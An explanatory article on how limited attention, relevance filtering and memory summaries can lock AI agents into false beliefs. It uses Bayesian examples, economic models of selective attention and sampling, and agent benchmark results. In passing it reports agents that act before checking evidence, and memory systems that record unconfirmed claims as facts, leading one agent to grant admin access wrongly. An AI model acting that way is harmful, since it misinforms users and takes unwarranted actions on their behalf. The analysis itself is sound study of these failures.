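# How limited attention and relevance filtering can lock in false beliefs in AI agents

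## What a locked-in false belief is, and how an agent could acquire one

An AI agent that investigates a question leaves most of the relevant material unread. It runs searches, looks over a ranked list of results, opens a few and keeps a short summary. If the agent already favours an answer, that answer may influence what it searches for, what it opens and what it keeps. A wrong answer may then survive because the agent seldom sees evidence against it. Researchers have begun to test whether this happens, using concepts largely from psychology and the theory of rational belief.

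An online shop's checkout page starts to time out because a new version of the payment module holds database connections open while it waits for a slow outside service. A developer asks a coding agent, a program that can read files, run commands and edit code, to find the cause. The first log entry the agent opens records a slow database query, so the agent concludes that the database is at fault. It searches the logs for "database error" and opens the top results, which are all database warnings. The payment module's log records the waits but doesn't contain the word "database", so the agent's searches never return it. The agent changes a database setting. Traffic happens to fall that evening, the timeouts stop, and the agent writes "checkout timeouts: database fault" in its notes. When the timeouts come back a week later, the agent reads its note and starts with the database.

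The shop example is invented, but *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. The benchmark tests whether agents can find the code responsible for 120 failures collected from 11 widely used distributed systems (software that runs across many machines). One failure occurred in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates such machines. The bug report is mostly about the quorum, the majority of machines that must agree before anything changes, and agents often searched only the quorum subdirectory. The faulty code was outside it, in the broader server directory, so no keyword search within the subdirectory could find it. The agents reached what Jiang and colleagues call "a wrong but coherent diagnosis".

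### Where information drops out

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Its context window is the text it can take in at once, including instructions, conversation, documents, and the results of earlier steps. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component called the retriever fetches documents that match a question and places them in the context window before the model answers. The model that draws a conclusion from the fetched text is called the reader. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In this loop, the model chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again. Persistent memory consists of notes the agent keeps outside the context window and loads in later sessions.

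An agent's belief here means a claim that it states, stores or acts on, with whatever confidence it expresses. This definition implies nothing about inner experience. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) likewise infers a model's beliefs from its output and leaves open whether models hold beliefs as people do.

The checkout agent could have missed the payment log at several points. It missed it at the first, because its query used words the log did not contain. Even with a broader query, the retriever might have ranked the log below dozens of database warnings and left it out, since a retriever returns only the top few matches. Both steps are examples of relevance filtering, which means choosing what to retrieve, read or keep by how well it matches the current question or belief. Next, the agent decides which results to open. In the search experiments in *Cognitive Bias Signatures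 in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), each search returns at most three documents, each with a title and a short snippet, and the agent must use another step from a fixed budget to read one in full. An agent that is confident of its answer may see no reason to do so.

Opening a document may not change an agent's belief, because the agent still has to draw a conclusion from it. The agent may also act too early. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes agents that edit code or submit a fix before examining the relevant evidence, with no independent check on whether they have seen enough.

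An agent can lose information again when it stores a summary. In compaction, a model condenses a conversation that has nearly filled its context window and continues from the condensed version. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later. These details can include doubt about a claim. In an example from *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a commercial memory product turned the remark "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into the stored fact "Alice's clearance is admin", and an agent then granted access based on it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of two personal agents' memories. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

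Agents differ in what they save. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, each session begins by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index of the agent's own notes, and the agent opens more detailed notes only when it needs them. The same documentation lists debugging fixes among the things the agent leaves out of its notes, so the "database fault" note represents agents with looser rules about what to save.

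### How much a piece of evidence should count

We can use Bayes' rule to judge whether the checkout agent is too confident, because it gives a standard for how much evidence should change the agent's confidence. In the rule's odds form, the odds between two hypotheses after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

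Suppose the agent starts with odds of 2 to 1 for the database over the payment module, which is a probability of about 67%. It then opens the payment log and finds long waits just before each timeout. Say that such waits would appear with probability 0.1 if the database were at fault and 0.8 if the payment module were. The new odds are

2/1 × 0.1/0.8 = 1/4,

and the probability of a database fault drops to 20%.

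The agent searched for "database error" instead, and found a warning. A busy database produces warnings on most days. If the search would find one with probability 0.9 when the database is at fault and 0.75 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the odds rise to 2.4 to 1 and the probability rises from 67% to about 71%. An agent that took the warning to be four times as likely under a database fault would reach 8 to 1, or 89%. Its mistake is to consider only how well the warning fits the favoured hypothesis. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes the same mistake in people, who often give weight to observations that are consistent with their hypothesis but would be about as likely if it were false.

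An agent that looks only where it expects to find support can still follow Bayes' rule and end with reasonable confidence, provided it allows for where it looked. The checkout agent could have read only database warnings and correctly been 71% confident, which would have left enough doubt to justify another search.

### Entrenchment and its neighbours

Belief entrenchment is a persistent tendency to keep or strengthen a belief when the available evidence does not warrant it. Available evidence includes what the agent could have obtained with the tools and budget it had, as well as the text already in its context window. Otherwise, an agent that avoided looking for contrary evidence would not count as entrenched. He et al. similarly define entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing leanings whatever the evidence. They look for a pattern over many cases because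 a single example seldom shows whether an update was biased or was right to agree with the earlier view. A rational reasoner cannot predict from its present belief which way that belief will move (the martingale property), and their Martingale Score measures departures from this property.

The line "checkout timeouts: database fault" could also be an example of any of four related ideas, depending on how the agent came to write and keep it.

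If the agent had searched every component's logs, and none of them had recorded the payment module's waits, the confidence in the note would be justified, though the note would still be false. A rational reasoner is sometimes wrong, and is often right to hold firm against weak objections.

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Nickerson stresses that it is usually unwitting, unlike a lawyer's deliberate effort to build a case. An agent that searched only for database errors, but crossed out its note as soon as the developer pasted in the payment log, would have shown confirmation bias in its search but no entrenchment. Conversely, an agent could search evenly each time and still return to the old answer because its software puts the old note at the top of every session.

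Motivated reasoning requires a wish for a particular conclusion. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes the motive to be accurate from the motive to reach a particular conclusion, and proposes that each affects which beliefs and strategies people use. Kunda argues that people cannot simply believe what they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable. The note would count as motivated reasoning only if something other than its truth favoured the database answer. Perhaps training rewarded the agent for closing tickets without involving the payments team, and the agent examined evidence more harshly when it pointed to that team. Nickerson counts biased handling of evidence as confirmation bias with or without such a motive, so a one-sided search alone does not show that the agent had one.

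Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view beyond what the evidence supports. Here the developer would have opened with "I think it's the database", and the same agent would have named the payment module without that remark. In practice, sycophancy is hard to tell apart from confirmation bias. Xiao and Yu have a user suggest a wrong name and ask the agent to check it, which gives the agent a seeded hypothesis, a candidate answer in place before the search begins. They note that any resulting errors could come from confirmation bias, trust in the user, or sycophancy.

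Philosophers also use "entrenchment" in a different sense. In the logic of belief revision, which studies how a reasoner should change its beliefs while keeping them consistent, Peter Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that more entrenched beliefs are more useful in inquiry, and that a reasoner who must give something up should start with the least entrenched. A law of nature, for example, should generally outlast a single factual report, so a belief can be highly entrenched in this sense for good reason.

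### The argument and its rival

The hypothesis that limited attention locks in false beliefs consists of four claims. Formal models make these claims precise, and experiments can test them one at a time.

1. The agent must select: it cannot retrieve, read and keep everything that bears on its question.
2. Its current belief guides the selection.
3. It does not correct for the selection when it judges what it found.
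4. So the error persists.

The first claim, that agents have limited attention, is the least disputed. Limited attention means any limit on how much an agent can retrieve, read, hold in context or process. A larger context window loosens only some of these limits. Anthropic reports that all models recall information less accurately as the context grows, though some decline more than others. One reason it gives is that their architecture relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens.

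The ZooKeeper case is suggestive but ambiguous evidence for the second claim, because the bug report itself emphasised the quorum. The agents may have followed the wording of their task rather than a belief they had formed. Jiang and colleagues also found that, when reports had no stack trace (a record of where the program crashed), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra located about 95% of the faulty code blocks if the report named the exact method and 66% if it pointed to no causal code. Early clues plainly matter, but reports without them also pose a harder problem, and even an agent with no early belief would do worse on them.

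The argument depends mostly on the third claim. To correct for selection, the checkout agent would have to discount warnings it went looking for and ask what its searches could not have found. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests the second of these by having a model decide whether a search that found nothing establishes a negative answer or leaves the matter unknown. For example, finding no payment errors in the database logs does not establish whether the payment module has a fault. Noticing a gap can be difficult even in a short text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models of that time were poor at detecting what someone had removed from a document. They did much better when a placeholder marked the gap, but search results have no placeholders for the documents a query missed.

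The inference in the fourth claim assumes that nothing from outside breaks the circle. A failing test or an irritated user can give the agent counter-evidence (evidence against the hypothesis it currently favours) that it never searched for. But memory can prevent the agent from encountering such evidence. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent that meets several timeouts from an outside service, stores the conclusion that the service has failed, and avoids the service in later sessions, so it never observes it working again.

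Jiang and colleagues give a rough measure of how often agents move away from their starting point. In 26 of 124 runs (21%), the agent's final diagnosis lay entirely outside the first two source files it inspected. The other 79% were not necessarily stuck, because an agent that opened the right file first had nothing to recover from.

The rival explanation is that agents obtain the contrary evidence and fail to use it. For example, the checkout agent could have opened the payment log, read about the long waits, and blamed the database anyway. Its final answer would be the same, and only the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, could show the difference. Xiao and Yu designed their experiments to distinguish these cases by recording whether a search returned counter-evidence, whether the agent opened it, and what the agent answered afterwards. The distinction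 affects the remedy, because a wider search may help an agent that never saw the evidence but would do little for one that read it and did not use it.

Some records of failed work favour the rival explanation. *Failure as a Process* (2026) classifies the decisive errors in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, and concludes that agents more often misuse information they have than lack the ability to solve the task. In one run, the system replied "sudo: not found", which means only that sudo, a program for running commands with administrator rights, was not installed. The agent inferred that it lacked permission and did not check. However, the classification compares misuse with inability, not with a failure to search, so it doesn't show which of the two explanations is more common.

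It can also be hard to tell whether an agent failed to obtain evidence or failed to use it. In another ZooKeeper failure that Jiang and colleagues examined, both successful and unsuccessful runs opened the decisive log file early on. The successful ones searched it for the word "Exception" and found the error. The others searched it for entries about elections, or read particular line numbers, and found only errors unrelated to the failure. Those agents had opened the file that contained the evidence but never saw the relevant lines, so their failure could be classified either way.

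## Models of how limited attention preserves a false belief

The ZooKeeper agents that opened the right log file and missed the decisive lines had the evidence available to them. Economists have built several mathematical models of people in a similar position, mostly to explain stereotypes, superstitions and spending on useless remedies. Although none of these describes a language model, we can use each one to identify exactly which evidence the agent loses and what it would have to do to correct its belief, and then ask whether an AI agent meets the same conditions.

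### Noticing only what already seems relevant

Schwartzstein's *Selective Attention and Learning* (2014) models an agent that learns to predict an outcome from two clues. The agent always notices one clue, but notices the other only if it already believes that clue helps with the prediction. In the 2009 working version, the agent makes a forecast each round and then learns the outcome. It records the second clue only if the probability it assigns to that clue being useful exceeds a threshold, which represents how busy the agent is. Otherwise it records a blank. It then applies Bayes' rule to its records, treating the blank as an ordinary value without considering what the missing clue might have been.

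Schwartzstein's example is a student who wants to predict whether people will be friendly. Of the student's encounters, 25% are with professors at work, 10% with professors at leisure, 25% with other people at work and 40% with other people at leisure. Everyone is friendly at leisure and nobody is friendly at work, so occupation makes no difference. But the student always notices occupation and never records the setting. In the student's records, professors are friendly in 0.10/0.35 = 29% of encounters, and other people in 0.40/0.65 = 62%. Further encounters strengthen the student's belief that being a professor makes people less friendly, until the student is certain of it.

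The checkout agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it always records database warnings, because they come first in the log, but never records the state of the payment module. Heavy traffic causes both warnings and timeouts, so timeouts will be more common after warnings than after periods without them. Each new incident then seems to confirm that the database is at fault.

An agent that starts below the threshold never recovers, because a column of blanks can't show whether the missing clue is useful. This result depends on how the agent treats the blanks. An agent that considered what the missing values might be could take the unexplained variation in friendliness as a sign that it had overlooked a cause.

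The model also implies that some false beliefs cannot last. The student cannot keep believing that professors are almost never friendly, because the student's own records show they are friendly 29% of the time. Someone with confirmation bias could keep that belief by explaining away each friendly professor. Schwartzstein's agent reads its records correctly and is wrong only about which factors to record.

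Schwartzstein also considers an agent whose attention fluctuates, so it always has some chance of recording the neglected clue. This agent eventually learns the truth, but it learns more slowly when a theory without the clue fits its observations well. The worst bias can therefore be the slowest to disappear. If the student met professors only at work and everyone else only at leisure, occupation would predict friendliness perfectly, so recording the setting would add no information.

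A language-model agent is probably closer to this second version, since models usually choose their words, and so their actions, with some randomness. The checkout agent might open the payment log by chance. But Schwartzstein's guarantee applies only in the long run, and an agent limited to a few dozen steps may finish its task before it opens the log.

The other assumption to check is that the agent can't recover what it failed to record. Schwartzstein compares this to a patient whose doctor suggests that a food allergy is causing headaches. The patient has no record of past meals and must start a food diary. A coding agent can often recover what it missed because the logs are still on disk, but not when compaction has removed a detail or nobody logged the relevant event.

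### When a wrong theory gets exposed

Errors can persist even if every past observation remains available. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) studies an agent whose theory of the world assigns zero probability to the truth. The agent notices only the data that, according to its theory, would help it make better decisions, so it has no reason to look for signs that the theory is wrong.

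Their main example is a patient who takes medicine for colds. The patient is unsure how often the medicine leads to a quick recovery, but is certain that quick recoveries are rare without it. Suppose half of the patient's colds end quickly with or without the medicine, but the patient believes that only one in five untreated colds does. The patient keeps track of the treated colds, correctly learns that half of them end quickly, and concludes that the medicine raises the chance of a quick recovery by 30 percentage points. The untreated colds would show that the medicine does nothing, but the patient sees no point in counting them.

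The data an agent collects for its own purposes sometimes reveal the error anyway. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this "incidental learning". In their model, the agent abandons its theory if, in the long run, the data it has noticed become infinitely more likely under the true theory than under its own.

Whether incidental learning happens depends on what the agent needs to track. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues describe a bagel seller who can charge one of two prices, charges the lower one in the false belief that it is more profitable, and adds up profits for tax purposes. If the seller is wrong about how many people buy at the lower price, profits will differ from expectations and the seller will notice the error. But if the seller is wrong only about how many would buy at the higher price, profits will match expectations and the seller will not notice. They base the example on a real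 bagel seller, an MIT-trained economist who chose quantities sensibly but persistently set poor prices. The economist Steven Levitt discovered this from the seller's records.

Uncertainty about demand helps a seller discover a false belief. If the best price depends on whether demand is currently high or low, and the seller doesn't know which it is, the seller must follow sales at both prices and will notice that one set of figures is wrong. A seller who already knows the level of demand has no reason to check.

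For the same reason, a large error can last longer than a small one. Suppose about half of colds clear up quickly without medicine. A patient who is certain that this never happens sees no reason to keep track of untreated colds. But if the patient wonders whether the chance is one in eight or one in four, and the answer affects whether to buy the medicine, they may count untreated colds and discover the true figure.

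A false belief is also easier to discover if the problem doesn't go away by itself. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out that someone with a supposed cure for baldness will eventually notice that they are still buying it, while someone with a supposed cure for colds may never find out, because colds always end. The checkout timeouts, like colds, stopped on their own. If they had continued all night, each failed database fix would have been evidence against the agent's theory.

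A language-model agent is unlikely to meet the assumption that it assigns zero probability to the truth. If a developer asked for possible causes of a checkout timeout, most models would probably list the payment module. The agent could still behave like the patient if it acted on its leading hypothesis without first listing the alternatives.

The agent also can't ignore irrelevant data as thoroughly as the model assumes. When it runs a command to print a log, the whole output enters its context window, including lines it didn't ask about, so it has more chances to learn something by accident. It loses some of those chances when it delegates. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues warn that a person who has others answer a narrow set of questions may never discover that they are the wrong questions. If the checkout agent asked a second agent to find the slowest database query, it would receive only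 the name of a query, which would not cast doubt on the database theory.

### Options that the agent stops trying

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that the agent can see what would have happened had it chosen differently, but an agent often learns about a tool, a data source or a line of investigation only by trying it. A bad first impression may therefore keep the agent from getting the experience that would correct that impression.

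Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe the hot stove effect, which arises when a learner repeats what has worked and avoids what has not. A learner that overrates an option will try it again and discover the mistake, but one that underrates an option will stay away, so the mistake will remain. Learners therefore become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones.

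Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even if a poor impression leads the learner to sample an option less rather than avoid it completely, as when a firm hires fewer graduates from a university after a disappointing start. In his illustration, an option's payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive or only one more if it is negative. Finally, it takes the unweighted average of all the payoffs it has seen.

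If the first two payoffs average +1, they total 2, and the learner observes ten more with an expected average of 0. The expected final average is therefore 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the learner observes only one more, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts affect the final average more because fewer payoffs follow them. Over all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average.

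This learner gives every observation equal weight but is still biased, because it ignores the rule that determined its sample size. Denrell also examines a Bayesian learner, which takes account of sample size. Its beliefs are correct on average, in keeping with the martingale property, but most such learners still underestimate the option. The share is 53.4% when payoffs are as noisy as in the example above, and 57.7% when the variance is five times as large. Learners who underestimate the option have seen fewer of its payoffs, so their estimates are less extreme than those of learners who overestimate it, and the errors balance out.

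Forgetting can reduce the bias. Denrell and March find that learners who adapt slowly or remember unreliably try risky and new options more often, but also persist longer with options that really are bad. The same trade-off would apply to the agent from *Belief Memory* that recorded that an outside service had failed. Deleting such notes would let the agent discover when a service was working again, but also make it waste steps on services that were still down.

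Researchers have used bandit tasks to test whether language models explore enough. In these tasks, a player repeatedly chooses between options and must learn their payoffs by trying them. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had agents delegate work to one of two peers for 50 rounds. Across 30 runs, the agents typically settled on one peer within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, and in many runs it was the worse one. Instructions to explore may help, since *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often committed early to worse options when the prompt gave only a general goal and left them to infer that they needed to explore.

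These results don't establish that the models have the hot stove bias, because a model can also neglect an option without having had a bad experience with it. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), both options paid out equally often, and the models almost always began with the same one. When their output had little randomness, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model switched after 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%, whereas a learner with the hot stove bias would have switched sooner. The models learned little about the other option because they kept to their initial habit, even after losses.

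*Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports behaviour closer to the hot stove effect. Based on use of the system rather than measurement, it says that a language model will abandon a research direction after one negative result, although first experiments often fail because of a bug. It also reports the opposite problem, in which the system keeps refining a mediocre approach until a person orders it to look elsewhere.

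Training on bandit tasks may not fix this. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), trained models made better choices overall than the original model, but they more often gave up the best option early and never returned to it.

### When reading has a cost

In the models so far, the agent misjudges which evidence is useful or avoids the option that would supply it. An agent may also leave evidence unread because reading it takes effort.

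*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) models an agent that receives a series of signals about a question with two possible answers. Each signal is right more often than not, and reading it takes a little effort. After enough signals, the benefit of reading another is too small to justify the effort, so the agent stops and ignores the rest. First impressions therefore count for more than later evidence, even though the agent correctly weighs everything it reads.

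Suppose each document supports the right answer with probability 0.6, and an agent with no initial preference stops reading when one answer is ahead by six documents. Each document multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the agent stops at odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, which is 92% confidence. The agent will be wrong 8% of the time, so it isn't overconfident, but when it is wrong, it will never read the documents that would have corrected it.

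The same rule can lead two agents to opposite conclusions. Halpern and colleagues imagine two people who start with slightly different beliefs and receive the same evidence, which first supports one answer and then supports the other more strongly. The person who already leaned towards the first answer becomes confident enough to stop reading, while the other continues and accepts the second answer.

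Limited memory has a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues describe a model by the economist Andrea Wilson in which an agent can't count its evidence and remembers only its position on a short scale between two answers. The agent does best if it ignores all but the strongest signal for each answer and makes the two ends of the scale hard to leave. For example, on a scale from 0 to 4, one agent might start at 1 and another at 2. Early evidence moves both down one step, to 0 and 1. When the evidence turns the other way, the agent at 0 tends to stay there while the other climbs to 4. A note such as "checkout timeouts: database fault" also leaves out how many observations supported the conclusion and how strong they were.

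*Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) starts from a similar short scale and lets the agent discard weak evidence. This is usually sensible because weak evidence mostly adds noise, but it misleads the agent when the evidence for a claim is rare and striking and the evidence against it is common and weak. Compte's example is the belief that more babies are born at full moon. A busy night in the maternity ward under a full moon seems to be strong evidence for the belief, while a busy night without one is very slight evidence against it and nobody notes it.

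A debugging agent could face the same kind of evidence. Suppose a server's backup job runs for 1% of the day, and the agent wants to know whether backups contribute to crashes. If they do, 2% of crashes will happen during a backup, compared with 1% if they don't. Out of 500 crashes, five happen during a backup, which is the number expected if backups don't contribute. Each of the five doubles the odds that backups contribute, so an agent that starts at even odds and records only these coincidences reaches odds of 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%. Each of the other 495 crashes multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.99, which looks negligible, but together they lower the probability to 17%.

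In Compte's model, an agent that knows how its evidence was censored is not misled. Handling evidence in large batches also tends to reduce the bias. A coding agent can count all 500 crashes with one command, which gives it an advantage over the nurses, but it loses that advantage if it reads incidents one at a time and notes only the remarkable ones.

Sometimes the agent must decide how closely to read a single item. Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, models a message with a free part that is right 60% of the time and a costly part that is right 80% of the time. Two people bet on whether A or B is true. A correct bet pays 1, and reading the costly part takes 0.1 from their winnings. One starts out 70% confident in A and the other 30%.

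Suppose the free part supports A and the costly part supports B. The free part raises the first person's confidence in A to 78%. Reading the costly part would then be worth only about 0.02 to them, so they skip it. The second person's confidence in A rises to 39%, which leaves enough doubt to make the costly part worth about 0.19. They read it, and their confidence falls to 14%. The gap between the two people grows from 40 points to 64. If the first person had read the whole message, their confidence in A would have dropped to 47%.

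Search results like those in Xiao and Yu's experiments have the same structure, because the snippet is free but opening the document takes a step. The first person in Vaccari's example *would* have read on if the free part had supported B. An agent that followed this rule would therefore open results whose snippets contradicted its belief, and would miss counter-evidence mainly in documents whose snippets seemed to agree with it. Whether language models value documents this way is an empirical question.

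Later evidence can count for less even when an agent doesn't have to gather it. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models judged whether to convict a defendant over three rounds of evidence. They discounted weak later evidence when it contradicted stronger earlier evidence. The models had been given all of this evidence but did not use it fully.

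### A filter between the agent and the documents

The next example uses invented numbers to separate the effect of one-sided selection from the effect of failing to correct for it.

An agent starts at even odds on a hypothesis H, which is false. Each document favours H with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.4 if H is false, and otherwise opposes it. A filter passes every document that favours H, but passes each opposing document only with probability r.

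The calculation is easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because each document shifts them by a fixed amount. Even odds correspond to 0. For an agent that ignores the filter, a document for H adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and a document against H subtracts 0.405.

Of every 100 documents, 40 favour H and all of them pass. The other 60 oppose H, and 60r of them pass. The agent that ignores the filter will drift towards H whenever 40 is greater than 60r, which means whenever r is below 2/3. At r = 0.25, 15 opposing documents pass, so the agent reads 40 documents for H and 15 against. The mean change per document read is

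0.405 × (40 − 15)/55 = 0.184.

After 20 documents, the log-odds for the false hypothesis H average about 3.7, which corresponds to a probability of 97.6%. Results vary by chance, but about 97 in 100 agents will lean towards H by then.

Now consider an agent that knows r. If H were true, 60 supporting and 10 opposing documents would pass, so 86% of what it read would favour H. If H is false, the figure is 73%. A supporting document is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.86/0.73, or about 1.18. An opposing document has a ratio of 0.14/0.27, or about 0.52. In log-odds these are +0.164 and −0.647, and the mean change is

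0.727 × 0.164 − 0.273 × 0.647 = −0.057.

This agent moves slowly towards the truth, even though most of what it reads supports H. The table gives the probability of H that corresponds to the mean log-odds after 20 documents.

| Chance that an opposing document passes (r) | Agent that ignores the filter | Agent that knows r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 16% | 16% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 97.6% | 24% |
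| 0 | 99.97% | 50% |

At r = 0, everything the agent reads favours H whether H is true or false, so the documents carry no information about H. An agent that knows this will stay at 50% however much it reads, which keeps it from becoming confident in a false belief but also from learning whether H is true.

The agent could still learn from the number of documents it had not seen. Compte notes that missing data can be informative to a Bayesian. If the agent knew that 50 documents matched its query and that the filter had let through only the 20 in favour of H, it could infer that the other 30 opposed H, and its probability for H would fall to about 2%. A retriever that returns a fixed number of top matches does not report how many other documents matched.

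The most demanding assumption in the example is that the agent knows r, since an agent rarely has a figure for how much its own query favours one side. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) sets up a related test, also in log-odds. A model must judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from, using its own chip and a report about another chip. The report is truthful 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this.

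The calculation so far holds r fixed, so the agent's belief doesn't affect which documents pass the filter. Suppose instead that the filter depends on the agent's current belief. At even odds, every document passes. Once the agent leans either way, documents that agree with it always pass, and documents that disagree pass with probability 0.25. As before, the agent doesn't account for the filter.

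Such an agent would eventually settle on the truth without a filter, but with this one it has a one-in-three chance of becoming ever more certain of H. If it starts at 60% confidence in H, the equivalent of having read one supporting document, the chance rises to three in four. In this example, much of the harm from a seeded hypothesis comes from its effect on what the agent sees next.

Real documents can vary far more in strength than the ones in this example, and a strong one can undo much of the harm. The payment log in the checkout case had a likelihood ratio of 8 against the database. An agent at 97.6% would drop to about 83% after reading one document of that strength, and to about 38% after two. But the checkout agent's searches could never return that log, so r was 0 for that document.

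## The case that entrenchment can be rational

Some of the agents in these models follow Bayes' rule exactly and still keep a false belief, which raises the question of whether entrenchment can be rational. A few philosophers and scientists argue that a reasonable person can become increasingly convinced of one side of a question, and can even predict that this will happen.

### What a reasoner expects to believe later

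People usually call such a drift irrational because it violates the martingale property. This property requires a reasoner's current probability for a claim to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely they now think each one is.

The property follows from the law of total expectation. Suppose that exactly one of the observations E₁, …, Eₙ will occur, and that the reasoner will respond to Eᵢ by adopting the conditional probability P(H | Eᵢ). The reasoner's expected future probability for H is then

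P(E₁)P(H | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ)P(H | Eₙ) = P(H and E₁) + … + P(H and Eₙ) = P(H).

*Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, an essay by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, gives an example. A coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. The observer therefore gives heads a probability of 60%. Heads would lower the observer's probability that the coin is fair to 41.7%, and tails would raise it to 62.5%. The weighted average is 0.6 × 41.7% + 0.4 × 62.5% = 50%, the observer's starting point.

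The property concerns the observer's own expectation. Someone who knew the coin was biased would expect the observer's probability to fall to about 48% on average, but the observer would have done nothing wrong.

An agent can also satisfy the property under its own assumptions and still drift in a direction that others can predict. When the agent that ignored the filter on its documents was at 50%, it thought it was equally likely to read evidence for H and against it, so it expected no change on average. An observer who was also at 50%, but knew that only a quarter of the documents against H passed the filter, would have expected the agent to reach about 56% after one document.

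### Evidence that is hard to interpret

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that people often violate the martingale property and may be rational to do so. One of his examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Cohen had no opinion on a technical dispute about meaning, but most Oxford students took one side and most Harvard students the other. Once he chose Oxford, he could predict which way his opinion would move, although the choice gave him no evidence about the dispute.

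Dorst's first premise is a standard for rational updating called the value of evidence. An update meets this standard if, beforehand, the person would rather leave any decision to their later self than make it now. They also expect their later opinions to be at least as accurate as their present ones. Many philosophers assumed that every update that meets the standard must obey the martingale property. Dorst proves that this is true if people can always be certain what their evidence makes it rational to think.

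His second premise is that they often can't be. He calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure how to respond to it.

The third premise is that a search tends to give clearer evidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Dorst imagines Haley, who has seven seconds to decide whether any English word fits a string with gaps, such as P_A_ET, which "planet" fits, or P_G_ER, which no word fits. She sees a string with a solution if a fair coin lands heads, and one without if it lands tails. If Haley finds a word, she can be certain there is one, but if she finds nothing, there may be no word or she may have missed an obvious one.

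Suppose Haley finds half of the words that exist. On the standard Bayesian account, when a search fails, she learns only that she found nothing, and her confidence that there is a word should drop to 1/3. Dorst adds that a string with a solution may contain subtle hints of one. Haley responds to these hints but can't be sure whether they are present. The rational confidence is 2/3 if she has missed a word and 1/3 if there is no word, but she can't tell which applies.

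| Outcome | Chance | Confidence in a word, standard account | Confidence in a word, Dorst's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Haley misses the word | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Haley finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

On Dorst's account, Haley can foresee that her confidence should rise on average, which violates the martingale property. She still has good reason to do the search, because in every row her confidence moves from 50% towards the truth, though it moves further when there is a word.

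Dorst tested the idea on 225 people, after excluding 25 others who failed attention checks. Each person judged four coin tosses. For "Headsers", as for Haley, heads meant the string had a solution, while for "Tailsers", tails meant it had one. After searching for solutions, Headsers were on average 57.7% confident of heads and Tailsers 36.3%. Two control groups saw marbles drawn from an urn instead. One colour settled the question and any other colour was weak evidence for the opposite answer, so the evidence was just as lopsided but easier to interpret. These groups averaged 54.6% and 48.1%, a much smaller gap.

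The experiment gives less support to Dorst's explanation than to the effect. His account implies that people who miss a word should be more confident than people who rightly find none. Among participants who reported finding nothing, the averages were 42% and 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference became significant only when Dorst counted a word as found if the participant reported 100% confidence, a change he had not planned.

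As Dorst notes, the results also don't show that participants could have predicted their own shifts. People who underestimated their skill at finding words would treat a failed search as weaker evidence than it is. They would produce similar averages even if their own credences satisfied the martingale property.

### How small shifts add up

In the last step of his argument, Dorst repeats the search with many coins. Haley's average confidence in heads should rise to about 58%, so she will become almost certain that more than half of the coins landed heads. A Tailser will become almost certain of the opposite, and both can predict this at the start.

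The value of evidence, in its full form, rules this out. If Haley were 90% sure that she would end up 90% confident, and trusted that later opinion, she would already have to be at least 81% confident. Dorst therefore relaxes the standard, requiring only that an update be expected to improve accuracy on the questions a person should care about. This leaves people free to forget trivial details.

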